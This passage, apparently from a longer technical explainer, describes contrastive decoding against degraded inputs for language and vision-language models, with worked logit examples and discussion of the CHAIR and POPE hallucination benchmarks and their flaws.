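# Contrastive decoding against degraded inputs, and its effect on reliance on model priors

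## Why models answer from their priors, and where the subtraction came from

Contrastive decoding against a degraded input is a way of generating text from a language model without retraining it. The model runs twice for every word it produces, once on everything the user supplied (the full view) and once on a copy with some of the evidence missing or damaged (the degraded view), such as a prompt without its document or a photograph under heavy noise. Each run scores the possible next words, and the method subtracts a weighted version of the second set of scores from the first. This should mostly cancel what the model would have written anyway and leave what the document or photograph contributed. Two groups published well-known versions in 2023, one for documents and one for images, and both offered them as a remedy for hallucination, which is content that the input does not support.

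### How a model chooses a token

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

Three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so here it would choose one of the other two about a third of the time. The chosen token is added to the text before the network computes the next set of logits, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the sentence. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling also affects how to interpret experiments. *Mitigating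 Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used plain sampling as the baseline for its image method, and a change that merely made sampling less random might improve on that baseline too.

A vision-language model adds pictures to this process without changing it much. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and an alignment network between them. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, the encoder is CLIP, the language model is Vicuna, and the alignment network has just two layers. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, the alignment network maps those into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the resulting "image tokens"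 as part of the prompt. Developers train the language model on text alone before they introduce image tokens, first with pairs of images and captions and then with instructions about images. If the image tokens carry little usable signal, the language model still produces a complete set of logits and a fluent sentence.

### Priors, faithfulness and hallucination

A model's prior is what it tends to say because of its training, regardless of what the current input shows. The usual term is "parametric knowledge" in papers on text and "language prior" in papers on images.

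In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, a language model from Meta, a document listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many the country had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct until the end of 2022. The paper attributes the mistake partly to outdated training data. Such a disagreement between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict.

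The answer "three" would have been both faithful, meaning it agrees with the document, and factual, meaning it agrees with the world. If a misprint in the document had credited Argentina with four titles, "four" would have been faithful but false. A model with newer training data might then correctly answer "three" and be unfaithful to the document. Subtracting the degraded view is meant to increase only faithfulness, so whether it improves the answer depends on whether the document is reliable.

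Most of the research on image tasks concerns object hallucination, which means mentioning or affirming an object that is not in the picture. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are definitely absent from objects whose presence can't be determined from the image, though the common benchmarks mostly ignore the difference. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example, in which a captioning model described a photograph as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. To trace the error, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted each word of a caption from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model, without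 the picture, predicted fork, spoon and bowl, which suggests that the fork in the caption came from an association with laid tables rather than from the image.

But the prior's suggestion is usually good. Plates of food on dining tables do tend to have forks beside them, so a model that adds a fork from its prior will often be right. Leng and colleagues, whose method is designed to counter such priors, call them "generally useful". Relying on a prior is therefore different from hallucinating. A model can ignore the picture and still answer correctly, and it can hallucinate without relying on a prior if it uses the picture but misrecognises what is there. Rohrbach and colleagues name both visual misclassification and language priors as leading causes of object hallucination, so a fall in the hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model relies less on its prior.

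There is decent evidence that priors cause a good share of the errors. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning models that hallucinated more also made errors closer to their text-only model's predictions. Li and colleagues tested four newer vision-language models on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent kinds in the collection. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with one. These findings are correlations, and they don't show where the models learned the priors. They could have learned them in the language model's text training or in later training on captioned images, which for many of these models included images from MSCOCO itself.

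### What CHAIR and POPE can detect

Most of the evidence on image methods rests on two measures. One of them, CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, scores free captions. A program looks for words in the caption that match the 80 MSCOCO objects or a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person), and compares them with the objects that annotators marked or that people mentioned in their own captions. CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, so lower scores are better. If a caption reads "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and there is no bench, one of its three objects is wrong, so CHAIR-I is 0.33 and CHAIR-S is 1.

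CHAIR's matching is crude. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people, where CHAIR counts the people as a hallucination. If a caption mentions two people when the picture shows one, CHAIR misses the error. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) points out that real objects may count as hallucinations if the annotators overlooked them. CHAIR also misses any hallucinated object outside the 80 categories, and CHAIR-S gives a caption with five hallucinations the same score as a caption with one.

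A more serious weakness for judging decoding methods is that the score depends heavily on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", average length rose from 64 to 91 and CHAIR-S from 32.7% to 62.7%. *OVFact* (2025) notes that a caption that names no objects scores perfectly. A decoding method that makes captions shorter or vaguer can therefore lower CHAIR without using the image any better, so careful papers now report other measures alongside it. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, reports the average caption length and an F1 score that includes object recall, the share of the objects present in the image that the caption mentions.

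Li and colleagues built POPE from yes-or-no questions instead of captions. It asks six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about each of 500 photographs, and the correct answer is yes for half of them and no for the other half. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. One draws them at random, one uses objects that are frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that often accompany what is in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a laid table without one. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

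POPE detects when a model says an absent object is present in answer to a direct question. It doesn't test colours, positions or counts, or measure how often a model would mention an absent object unprompted. The two errors are related, since one model's captions mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects it denied in POPE. POPE also doesn't show why an answer is wrong. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores an F1 of 66.7, and the original LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions, scored 67.0. If a model's logits separate present from absent objects but are consistently biased towards "yes", any constant shift towards "no" can raise its score. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) therefore reports this bias separately, as the percentage of "yes" answers minus 50.

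POPE's answer key has errors too. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. With corrected labels, the model with the best average F1 of the 17 they tested dropped to tenth. As models improve, annotators' mistakes make up a larger share of the models' apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) reports that its method for speeding up image-using agents gave 234 answers of one type that POPE marked wrong, of which the corrected labels make 137 right and remove 41 as ambiguous.

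The way an evaluation script reads the model's answer can also distort the score. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that LLaVA-1.5 always begins its answer with the "Yes" or "No" tokens that include a preceding space. A script that instead compares the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space is using tokens that the model never produces there. On the adversarial questions, this lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1 with the same model and the same answers. The 6.1-point difference is larger than the adversarial gain in five of the six hallucination papers they surveyed. None of the six states how it read the answers, so this does not prove that any of the gains is false, but a gain of a point or two on POPE is weak evidence unless the baseline was scored with the same script.

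### From two models to two inputs

The subtraction is older than the concern with hallucination. Chat models of the mid-2010s had a dull habit: they replied "I don't know" to nearly everything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, blamed the scoring rule. A system that picks the reply $T$ with the highest probability given the message $S$ will favour replies that are probable after any message. They proposed to score replies by

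$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T),$$

where the second term is the reply's probability without the message and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, a measure of how much likelier the message makes the reply. On Twitter conversations the rule raised the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.107 to 0.175, and overlap with human replies rose slightly as well. It also ran into a difficulty that has followed the idea ever since. The subtracted term penalised fluent replies along with generic ones, and some output became ungrammatical. Li and colleagues' remedy was to apply the penalty only to the first few words.

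*Coherence boosting* (Malkin, Wang and Jojic, 2021) brought the subtraction into a single pretrained model. It ran the model on the whole text and again on only the last few tokens, then penalised what the model predicted from the short context. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, chats for a moment, and then says "My name is". With the full conversation, the model's top two predictions were "Alex" at 1.9% and "Natasha" at 1.7%. With the short context, "Natasha" had a probability of only 0.0042%. The full conversation had made "Natasha" about 400 times likelier, so the adjustment raised it to 20.5%, ahead of "Alex" at 2.2%.

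Whitammer and colleagues attribute models' underuse of text in their input to training, which rewards predictions from short and long contexts alike and includes few passages in which a distant word determines the next one. Larger models needed less correction on their test of long-range prediction. The best weight on the short context fell from 0.6 for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

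Ho and Salimans (2022) separately developed nearly the same arithmetic for image generation in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise in steps. At each step, their method computes one estimate with the requested label (say, a breed of dog) and one without it, then pushes the result away from the second. The pictures match the label better but vary less. The papers for both 2023 methods cite this as related work, but the training differs. Ho and Salimans dropped the label at random during training, so their network learned to make estimates without one. Standard vision-language models aren't trained to answer questions about photographs buried in noise, so their logits in that condition may not accurately reflect their priors.

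*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name and used two models of very different size. The "expert" was a large model such as OPT-13B, and the "amateur" was the smallest model in the same family, with 125 million parameters. Small models produce more repetitive and incoherent text than large ones, so a token to which the expert assigns a much higher probability than the amateur does should be a good one. But the amateur is "not always mistaken", since it has learned grammar and common sense. To keep the subtraction from penalising these, the method first discards every token to which the expert assigns a low probability. Human judges found the resulting text more coherent than text from ordinary sampling. The approach did not carry over to summarisation, where using a small summarising model as the amateur made the output worse than using no amateur, because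 the small model's most probable outputs were themselves good.

Li and colleagues also noted that there is nothing to contrast when the expert and amateur are the same model with the same input, but that shortening the amateur's context turns the method into the 2015 mutual-information rule. In 2023, Shi and colleagues applied this special case to documents, and Leng and colleagues did the same for images, adding noise instead of shortening the input.

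Using one model with two inputs changed what the difference between the runs means. Between a large and a small model, the difference reflects ability: facts the small model never learned, and faults that are mostly gone in the large one. When the same model runs on both inputs, any difference has to come from the change to the input, which makes it a much better guide to faithfulness. This method also doesn't need a second model with a matching vocabulary. It takes more compute, however, because the second run uses the full-sized model instead of one with about a hundredth of the parameters. With the degraded input, the model also retains all its grammar and general knowledge, including the many priors that happen to be right, so the subtraction can do more damage. And if a mistake gets the same score with both inputs, such as an object that the model misrecognises with or without added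 noise, the scores cancel out and the mistake stays in the answer.

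## How the subtraction changes the choice of a token

Whether a token gains or loses from the subtraction follows from one short formula. Shi and colleagues reach it by starting from probabilities instead of logits. They take a token's full-view probability and multiply it by the factor by which the evidence has raised it, with an exponent α that sets how strongly this factor counts:

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p_{\text{full}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y)}{p_{\text{deg}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

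The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose α is 1 and two tokens each have a probability of 20% with the document in the prompt. If the first token's probability is 5% without the document, its ratio is 4 and its product is 0.8. If the second token's probability is still 20% without the document, its ratio is 1 and its product is 0.2. The first token is now four times as likely as the second.

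Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a subtraction, $(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{full}} - \alpha \log p_{\text{deg}}$. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, and that total is the same for every token in a given pass. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all tokens, so logits can replace log-probabilities:

$$\tilde p = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{full}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{deg}}\big] = \text{softmax}\big[z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{deg}})\big]$$

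*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) uses the same cancellation for a different purpose, to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. In the second form, the bracket $z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{deg}}$ is the contrastive adjustment, and α is the amplification weight. At α = 0 the formula gives ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues use the same rule for images, and *MACD* (2026) uses it for video, with a degraded view that masks objects and frames.

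The symbols vary between papers. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses a weight γ equal to 1 + α, so its γ = 1.5 is α = 0.5 here. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) uses β for the amplification weight and α for the plausibility cutoff.

### What the ratio measures

The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the evidence and the token, which also appeared in the 2015 rule against dull chat replies. It is zero if the evidence leaves the token's probability unchanged and positive if the evidence raises it. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, describes the two probabilities as the model's belief before and after it sees the document. For images, the logarithm is only approximately the pointwise mutual information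 when the second pass gets a noisy picture, because the ratio then compares the token's probabilities under two pictures rather than with and without a picture.

The full-view probability already includes the evidence, since it equals the degraded-view probability times the ratio. The rule multiplies it by the ratio again, raised to the power α, so the evidence counts 1 + α times, or twice at α = 1. If the model's original probabilities were correct, counting the evidence more than once would make them wrong.

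Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, give a model of the error under which the extra counting is justified. They assume that the full-view log-probabilities are a blend: a share g comes from an ideal model that uses the image properly, and the remaining 1 − g comes from the same model without the image. Solving for the ideal model gives the subtraction rule with

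$$\alpha = \frac{1-g}{g}.$$

So α = 1 is the right correction for a model that gives the image half the weight it should, and α = 0.5 for one that gives it two thirds. A model that already uses the image fully has g = 1 and needs no subtraction. In their account, g shrinks as the caption gets longer, but the arithmetic at each token is the same. The argument assumes that the model's error is giving the image too little weight. If the model has misread the image, the misreading is part of the evidence, and setting α = 1 doubles its weight too.

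### A black banana and a yellow one

Leng and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a black banana among other colourful fruit. As they add noise to the photograph, the probability of "black" falls and the model shifts towards the usual banana colours, yellow and green. The example below applies the rule to such a case, using invented numbers, α = 1 and only three candidate tokens.

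| Token | Full-view logit | Degraded-view logit | Contrastive adjustment | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 49% | 14% |
| black | 1.8 | 0.2 | +1.6 | 3.4 | 40% | 83% |
| green | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 11% | 3% |

Ordinary greedy decoding would narrowly favor "yellow". Seeing the clean picture instead of the degraded one raises the probability of "black" from 8% to 40%, which is not quite enough to overcome the prior. After the subtraction, greedy decoding answers "black", and sampling does so about five times in six instead of two times in five.

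For an ordinary yellow banana, suppose the full-view logits are 3.0 for "yellow" and 1.0 for "green", and the degraded-view logits are 2.9 and 0.2. The adjusted logits are then 3.1 and 1.8, so the correct answer's lead falls from 2.0 to 1.3. With only these two candidates, the chance of sampling the wrong answer rises from 12% to 21%.

The model already favoured "yellow" with the noisy picture, because bananas usually are yellow, so the clean picture raised that token's logit by only 0.1. It raised the logit for "green" by 0.8, perhaps because the banana has a green stalk. The rule credits a token only for what the clean picture adds, so it penalises correct and incorrect priors alike, and the two sets of logits contain nothing that distinguishes them. Greedy decoding would still correctly answer "yellow" at α = 1, but it would answer "green" for any α above about 2.9.

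### When one token gains on another

The two bananas are instances of a condition that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state for any pair of tokens. Write $\Delta_A$ for the contrastive adjustment of token A and $\Delta_B$ for that of token B. Then

$$\text{A's lead over B after} = \text{A's lead before} + \alpha\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B).$$

The rule raises A's score relative to B's only if A's adjustment is larger. If the adjustments are equal, the gap between their scores doesn't change, and if B's is larger, B gains on A, regardless of which one the image actually shows. Other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect this comparison.

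An adjustment's sign therefore means little by itself. Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 multiple-choice questions about which object was in a photograph, and recorded the logits from both views. One of the methods they tested, AvisC, degrades the model's internal representation of the image instead of the image itself. On the questions where AvisC corrected a wrong answer, it raised the real object's logit by 17.44 and the strongest hallucinated object's logit by 16.16. The choice of token depends on the difference between these adjustments, which favoured the real object by only 1.28. On questions where a similar method, SID, turned a right answer into a wrong one, it lowered the real object's logit by 0.76 and raised the hallucinated object's by 1.52, a shift of 2.28 towards the wrong answer.

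The lead changes linearly with α, so two tokens swap places at most once as α grows. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this crossing point in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. For the black banana, "yellow" starts 0.2 ahead and "black" gains 2.0 for each unit of α, so they cross at α = 0.1. Above that value, the lead of "black" keeps growing with α, without limit. The same happens when the rule pushes towards the wrong token.

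Their analysis also shows that the subtraction can improve only a narrow set of greedy choices. If a document has already moved the correct token into first place in the full view, greedy decoding picks it without the subtraction. If the document has moved the correct token back, a positive α moves it further back. The subtraction can help when the document has moved the correct token closer to first place but not into it, as with the black banana. Sampling leaves more room for improvement, since a larger lead makes the correct token more likely to be chosen even when it was already first.

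Jiang and colleagues also prove that the adjusted distribution is the unique best solution to a trade-off between staying close to the full view and moving away from the degraded view. At α = 1, distance from the degraded view counts half as much as closeness to the full view. The trade-off does not account for correctness, so the rule improves the answer only if moving away from the degraded view also moves toward the truth.

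The subtraction also applies to the token that ends the text. It shortens the output if the model gives this token a higher probability with the full input than with the degraded one, and lengthens the output if the probability is lower. Jiang and colleagues call this length distortion. It particularly affects image captioning results because CHAIR scores depend heavily on length.

### Views that agree, flat views and noise

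If the two views give identical predictions, every adjustment is zero and the output is the same as in ordinary decoding for any α. Shi and colleagues note this for a document that is irrelevant to the next token. Within a sentence, the two predictions very often nearly agree. Favero and colleagues found that models predict prepositions and conjunctions about equally well with and without the image. The same is true of the end of "peanut butter" once the text has reached "Peanut bu".

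The words already written also affect the adjustment, because each chosen token is added to the input of both passes. Once a caption has described enough of a room, even the pass without the picture gives "kitchen" a high probability, so the adjustment for that word shrinks. At each step, the rule amplifies the evidence that the text so far doesn't already contain.

When the two views agree, the subtraction does no harm because the weights 1 + α and −α add up to 1, which leaves the full-view logit in place. The original rule for two models, in *Contrastive Decoding* by Li and colleagues, scored tokens only by the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. Their example is the word "unicorn", which their model splits into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both the large and the small model give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is almost zero (0.0006), well below the scores of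 some bad continuations. With the full-view logit included, "orn" keeps most of its lead at moderate values of α. But as O'Brien and Lewis point out, the ratio dominates when α is very large, and bad continuations can then outscore "orn" again.

If the degraded view is so damaged that it gives every token the same logit, subtracting it has no effect on the probabilities. The full-view logits are still multiplied by 1 + α, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to 1/(1+α), or 0.5 at α = 1. Temperature divides all logits before the softmax, and a value below 1 sharpens the distribution. For the black banana, this would raise "yellow" from 49% to 58% and leave "black" at 39%. The wrong answer would become more likely, and the prior would lose no influence.

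Sharpening can occur in less extreme cases too. If noise simply halves every difference between logits, then at α = 1 the subtraction multiplies the full-view logits by 1.5, which again only lowers the temperature, to about 0.67. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding gives the same answer. Sampling produces fewer unlikely tokens, and on a benchmark where the model's first choice is usually right, that alone should raise the score.

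At least in text, subtracting a real degraded view does more than sharpen the distribution. Sanchez and colleagues ran Falcon-7B, an open language model, on about 33,000 prompts and measured the entropy of its predictions, meaning how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. The subtraction lowered the average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7, so it clearly did sharpen the predictions. But it also changed the ranking of the top tokens to some extent, which a change of temperature can't do. Separating the two effects in an experiment would require comparing the method with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature, or using greedy decoding throughout.

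The third special case concerns tokens that are very improbable in both views. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous for no good reason. Li and colleagues found an extreme example in a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace, where the best continuation was "1961". The large model assigned the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the small one assigned it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The resulting ratio of nearly 40,000 was the highest of any token, so the ratio-only rule would have chosen "NetMessage".

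Keeping the full-view probability in the formula reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. With these same two probabilities and α = 1, the product for "NetMessage" is about 0.0001, too small to matter much. At α = 2 it is about 4, more than any token with a ratio near 1 can reach. Sanchez and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked the vocabulary at each step by the difference between the views with and without the prompt. Much of the ranking made sense, with "dragon" and "Cathedral" near the top and "Queensland" and "1913" near the bottom, but at one step the fragment "ukong" ranked first.

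### The plausibility cutoff

Li and colleagues' remedy was to let the full view decide which tokens may compete at all. The plausibility cutoff keeps a token y only if

$$p_{\text{full}}(y) \ge \beta \cdot \max_{w}\, p_{\text{full}}(w),$$

and sets the probability of every other token to zero. Li and colleagues used β = 0.1, and so did Leng and colleagues. In terms of logits, as O'Brien and Lewis write it, a token must be within log β of the top one, which for β = 0.1 means no more than 2.3 below it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives the reason in plain terms: a token that is very improbable with the normal prompt should not appear in the output, however well it scores on the ratio. The same paper concedes that the cutoff departs from the probabilistic reading of the rule, and keeps it because it works well in practice.

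The effect of the cutoff is visible if we add a nonsense token to the black banana example, with a logit of −4.0 in the full view and −12.0 in the degraded view. Its full-view probability is 0.12%, but its adjusted logit at α = 1 is 4.0, higher than the 3.4 of "black". Without a cutoff, the model would produce the nonsense token 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 4.9%, a tenth of the 49% full-view probability of "yellow". This removes the nonsense token but keeps "black" and "green", so "black" again has the highest adjusted logit.

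The cutoff also protects easy choices. When the top token has more than about 91% of the full-view probability, no other token can reach a tenth of the top token's probability, so only one candidate remains and the subtraction can't change the choice. This happens with "orn" after "unic". In the yellow banana example, "yellow" has 88%, which puts the threshold at 8.8%, so "green" remains a candidate with 12%. The subtraction still reduces the lead of "yellow", the correct answer.

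Before the subtraction, the cutoff removes every token more than 2.3 logits behind the most likely one, even a correct token that the evidence strongly supports. It also removes improbable tokens when α is zero, so under sampling it may raise a benchmark score with no contribution from the degraded view.

Not every method includes the cutoff. Shi and colleagues' formula omits it, and Favero and colleagues instead skip the subtraction whenever the full view gives its top token a probability above a set threshold, because subtracting would sometimes penalise "correct but obvious tokens". *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) had earlier used a similar condition for summaries, subtracting only at steps where the entropy of the full view is high. Both conditions prevent the subtraction from changing confident predictions, but neither removes improbable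 tokens at the uncertain steps where it does run, which are also the steps with the most improbable tokens.

### What the second pass costs

The second forward pass (run through the network) for each token takes nearly as long as the first. On news articles, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token for ordinary decoding and 0.077 with the subtraction. For LLaVA-1.5, *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) reports that Leng and colleagues' method increases the time per token from 29.65 to 56.04 milliseconds.

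The overhead can look smaller when measured in arithmetic operations. In Xu's formula, the degraded pass omits the document, so it repeats only the work for the question and the answer. For a 1,000-token document, a 20-token question and an 80-token summary, this adds only 9% more operations. But the model reads the document once and writes the summary one token at a time, and each new token needs a second pass through every layer. Computing both passes together as a batch can recover some of the speed but uses more memory.

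Memory use always goes up because the two passes need separate key-value caches, which store intermediate results for the tokens already processed (*Less is More*, 2025). The size of the increase depends on the degraded view. In *NoLan* (2026), using a noisy copy of the image raised memory use from 13.57 to 15.09 GB and the time per token from 0.458 to 0.754 seconds. Removing the image from the second pass left far fewer tokens to process, so memory use rose only to 13.59 GB and the time per token to 0.608 seconds.

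The two passes can also save time by sharing part of the network. *YARD* (2026) runs the early layers once and splits into a clean and a degraded branch only in the middle. This took 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary decoding and 5.1 for two separate passes. The older approach of using a small second model needs even less extra computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur adds 3.25% to the operations of a 65-billion-parameter expert.

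The subtraction doubles the computation, which could instead be used to run a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared the subtraction with ordinary decoding from a model twice the size, which takes roughly the same computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine standard language tasks, and each method did better on two of the other four. The subtraction, however, doesn't require training a larger model or holding it in memory.

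The method requires the candidate tokens' scores from both passes and control over which token comes next, but not access to the model's weights. It cannot be used with a service that returns only finished text. A service that lists the few most probable tokens at each step is a partial solution at best, because the tokens that gain most from the subtraction are improbable given the degraded input and may well be missing from the list for that pass.

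## How the degraded view is made

Subtracting the degraded view cancels whatever the two views have in common. This is useful if the degraded view contains the prior and little else, but nobody can extract a prior from a model directly, so every method damages the input and assumes that the prior is what remains. If some of the evidence survives the damage, the degraded view also favours the right answer, and the subtraction penalises that answer. If the damage goes too far, it may remove whatever triggered the prior.

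An image of a laid table without a fork shows how hard it is to remove the right amount of information. An ideal degraded view would hide the spot where a fork might lie but keep the plates and table that suggest one. The model would then give "fork" a higher probability than it does with the full view, and the subtraction would lower that word's score. Most methods of degrading the image remove much more than that, or much less.

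### Removing the document or the image

The simplest way to degrade the input is to remove the evidence. In context-aware decoding, Shi and colleagues' method for text, the second pass gets the question and the answer so far, but no document. For the question about Argentina's World Cups, this leaves the model with only its parametric knowledge, which the method is meant to subtract. The second pass sees only the parts of the document that the answer has already repeated. Removing the document can also change the task. A request to summarise "the article above" makes no sense without an article, and a chat model may ask for the missing text instead of guessing what it contained.

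In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models (LVLMs) via Language-Contrastive Decoding (LCD)*, Manevich and Tsarfaty (2024) give the language model inside the vision-language model the prompt and the caption so far, but not the image. In their example, the caption has reached "An image of a man walking his", and the picture shows a bear. The language model alone strongly favours "dog", so subtracting its prediction lowers "dog" relative to "bear". At each token, the amplification weight is a constant divided by the entropy of the text-only prediction, so the subtraction is strongest where the language model is most certain.

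How well a text-only pass represents a model's prior may depend on the model's training. InstructBLIP's developers froze its language model while training the connection to the image encoder, so without an image it does what it originally learned to do. On detailed captions, Manevich and Tsarfaty lowered CHAIR-S by about ten points for both InstructBLIP versions they tested, but by only six for LLaVA-1.5 and five for mPLUG-Owl2. They suggest that frozen language models have a stronger bias to correct. Their results also fit the explanation that a text-only pass estimates the prior better in a model whose language part never adapted to images.

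A text-only view misses priors that depend on what is in the picture. If the picture shows a table that the caption hasn't yet mentioned, the language model isn't especially likely to predict a fork from the text alone, so the subtraction can't remove a hallucinated one. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared several degraded views on yes-or-no questions and found that removing the image gave noisier, less predictable outputs than the others.

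A variant keeps the image's place in the prompt but sets all its features to zero. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, use this view to find and penalise tokens that gain little from the image. No real image produces all zeros, so to check whether this distorted their results, they also tried shuffled features, random features with the same variance as the originals, and an embedding trained on 100 images to stand for "no visual input". On open-ended questions graded by another model, zeros scored 3.55, the trained embedding 3.48, shuffled features 3.22 and random features 3.15.

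The first two scores are close, so zeros do not seem to be an especially bad stand-in for a missing image. Zhao and colleagues think the other two views did worse because the model could still try to use the damaged features. The test had at most 96 questions and a single grader, so I would not read much into the ranking of the last two. In the same study, zeroing the features barely changed InstructBLIP's predictions, so subtracting the zeroed view would do almost nothing for that model.

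### Adding noise to the image

Leng and colleagues call their method visual contrastive decoding (VCD). The second pass gets the same prompt and the same photograph, covered in Gaussian noise, which means random values drawn from a normal distribution. They add the noise in small steps, as developers do when they train diffusion models:

$$q(v_t \mid v_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(v_t;\ \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,v_{t-1},\ \gamma I\big)$$

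Here $v_0$ is the original photograph and $v_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps. Each step fades the picture by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and adds noise of variance γ, independently for every pixel value (hence the identity matrix $I$). After $T$ steps the result is

$$v_T = (1-\gamma)^{T/2}\,v_0 + \sqrt{1-(1-\gamma)^T}\;\varepsilon,$$

where ε is noise of variance 1. Leng and colleagues set γ to 0.1. If the pixel values also have variance 1, the photograph accounts for 35% of the variance after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. The number of steps therefore controls how much evidence survives.

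The case that noise brings out the prior rests partly on the black banana example, in which the model's answer about the colour shifts towards "yellow" and "green" as the noise increases. It also rests on two tests with MSCOCO photographs, where noise made models more likely to hallucinate the kinds of object that are common in the collection, and three objects that often appear with dining tables. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern of errors in undamaged photographs, so noise does seem to produce more of the errors that the method is meant to remove.

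These are averages, but the subtraction acts on single tokens. It can correct an answer only if the noisy view favours the particular wrong word that is about to beat the right one. A model that can't make out a picture will tend to guess common objects, so almost any severe damage would increase hallucinations of common objects. The banana photograph is only one example of the noisy view favouring the wrong word that needs to be suppressed.

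In *Self-Introspective Decoding*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on the damaged input alone. They found that noise did not lower performance much, especially on yes-or-no questions, and concluded that the correct token usually still had the highest probability. A good deal of evidence must therefore survive the noise. The subtraction then removes much of the support for the right answer along with the prior, and random changes in the other logits can add errors.

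Degradations other than noise can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues also shrank images by a factor of 32 on each side and then enlarged them again. This reduces a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels to 20 by 15 before it is enlarged, which keeps patches of colour but few outlines. The models' answers had similar entropy to their answers with noise. Across all the views they tried, those that produced higher-entropy answers generally reduced hallucination more.

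Sharpening can't explain the last finding, because Lee and colleagues always took the most probable first token, which sharpening doesn't change. A shift towards "Yes" or "No" could still explain some of the gains.

There are two reasons to doubt that a very noisy view shows the prior at all. One is the mismatch with the training data mentioned earlier. The language model might process the features of static as it would those of gravel or snow, instead of as a sign that nothing is visible.

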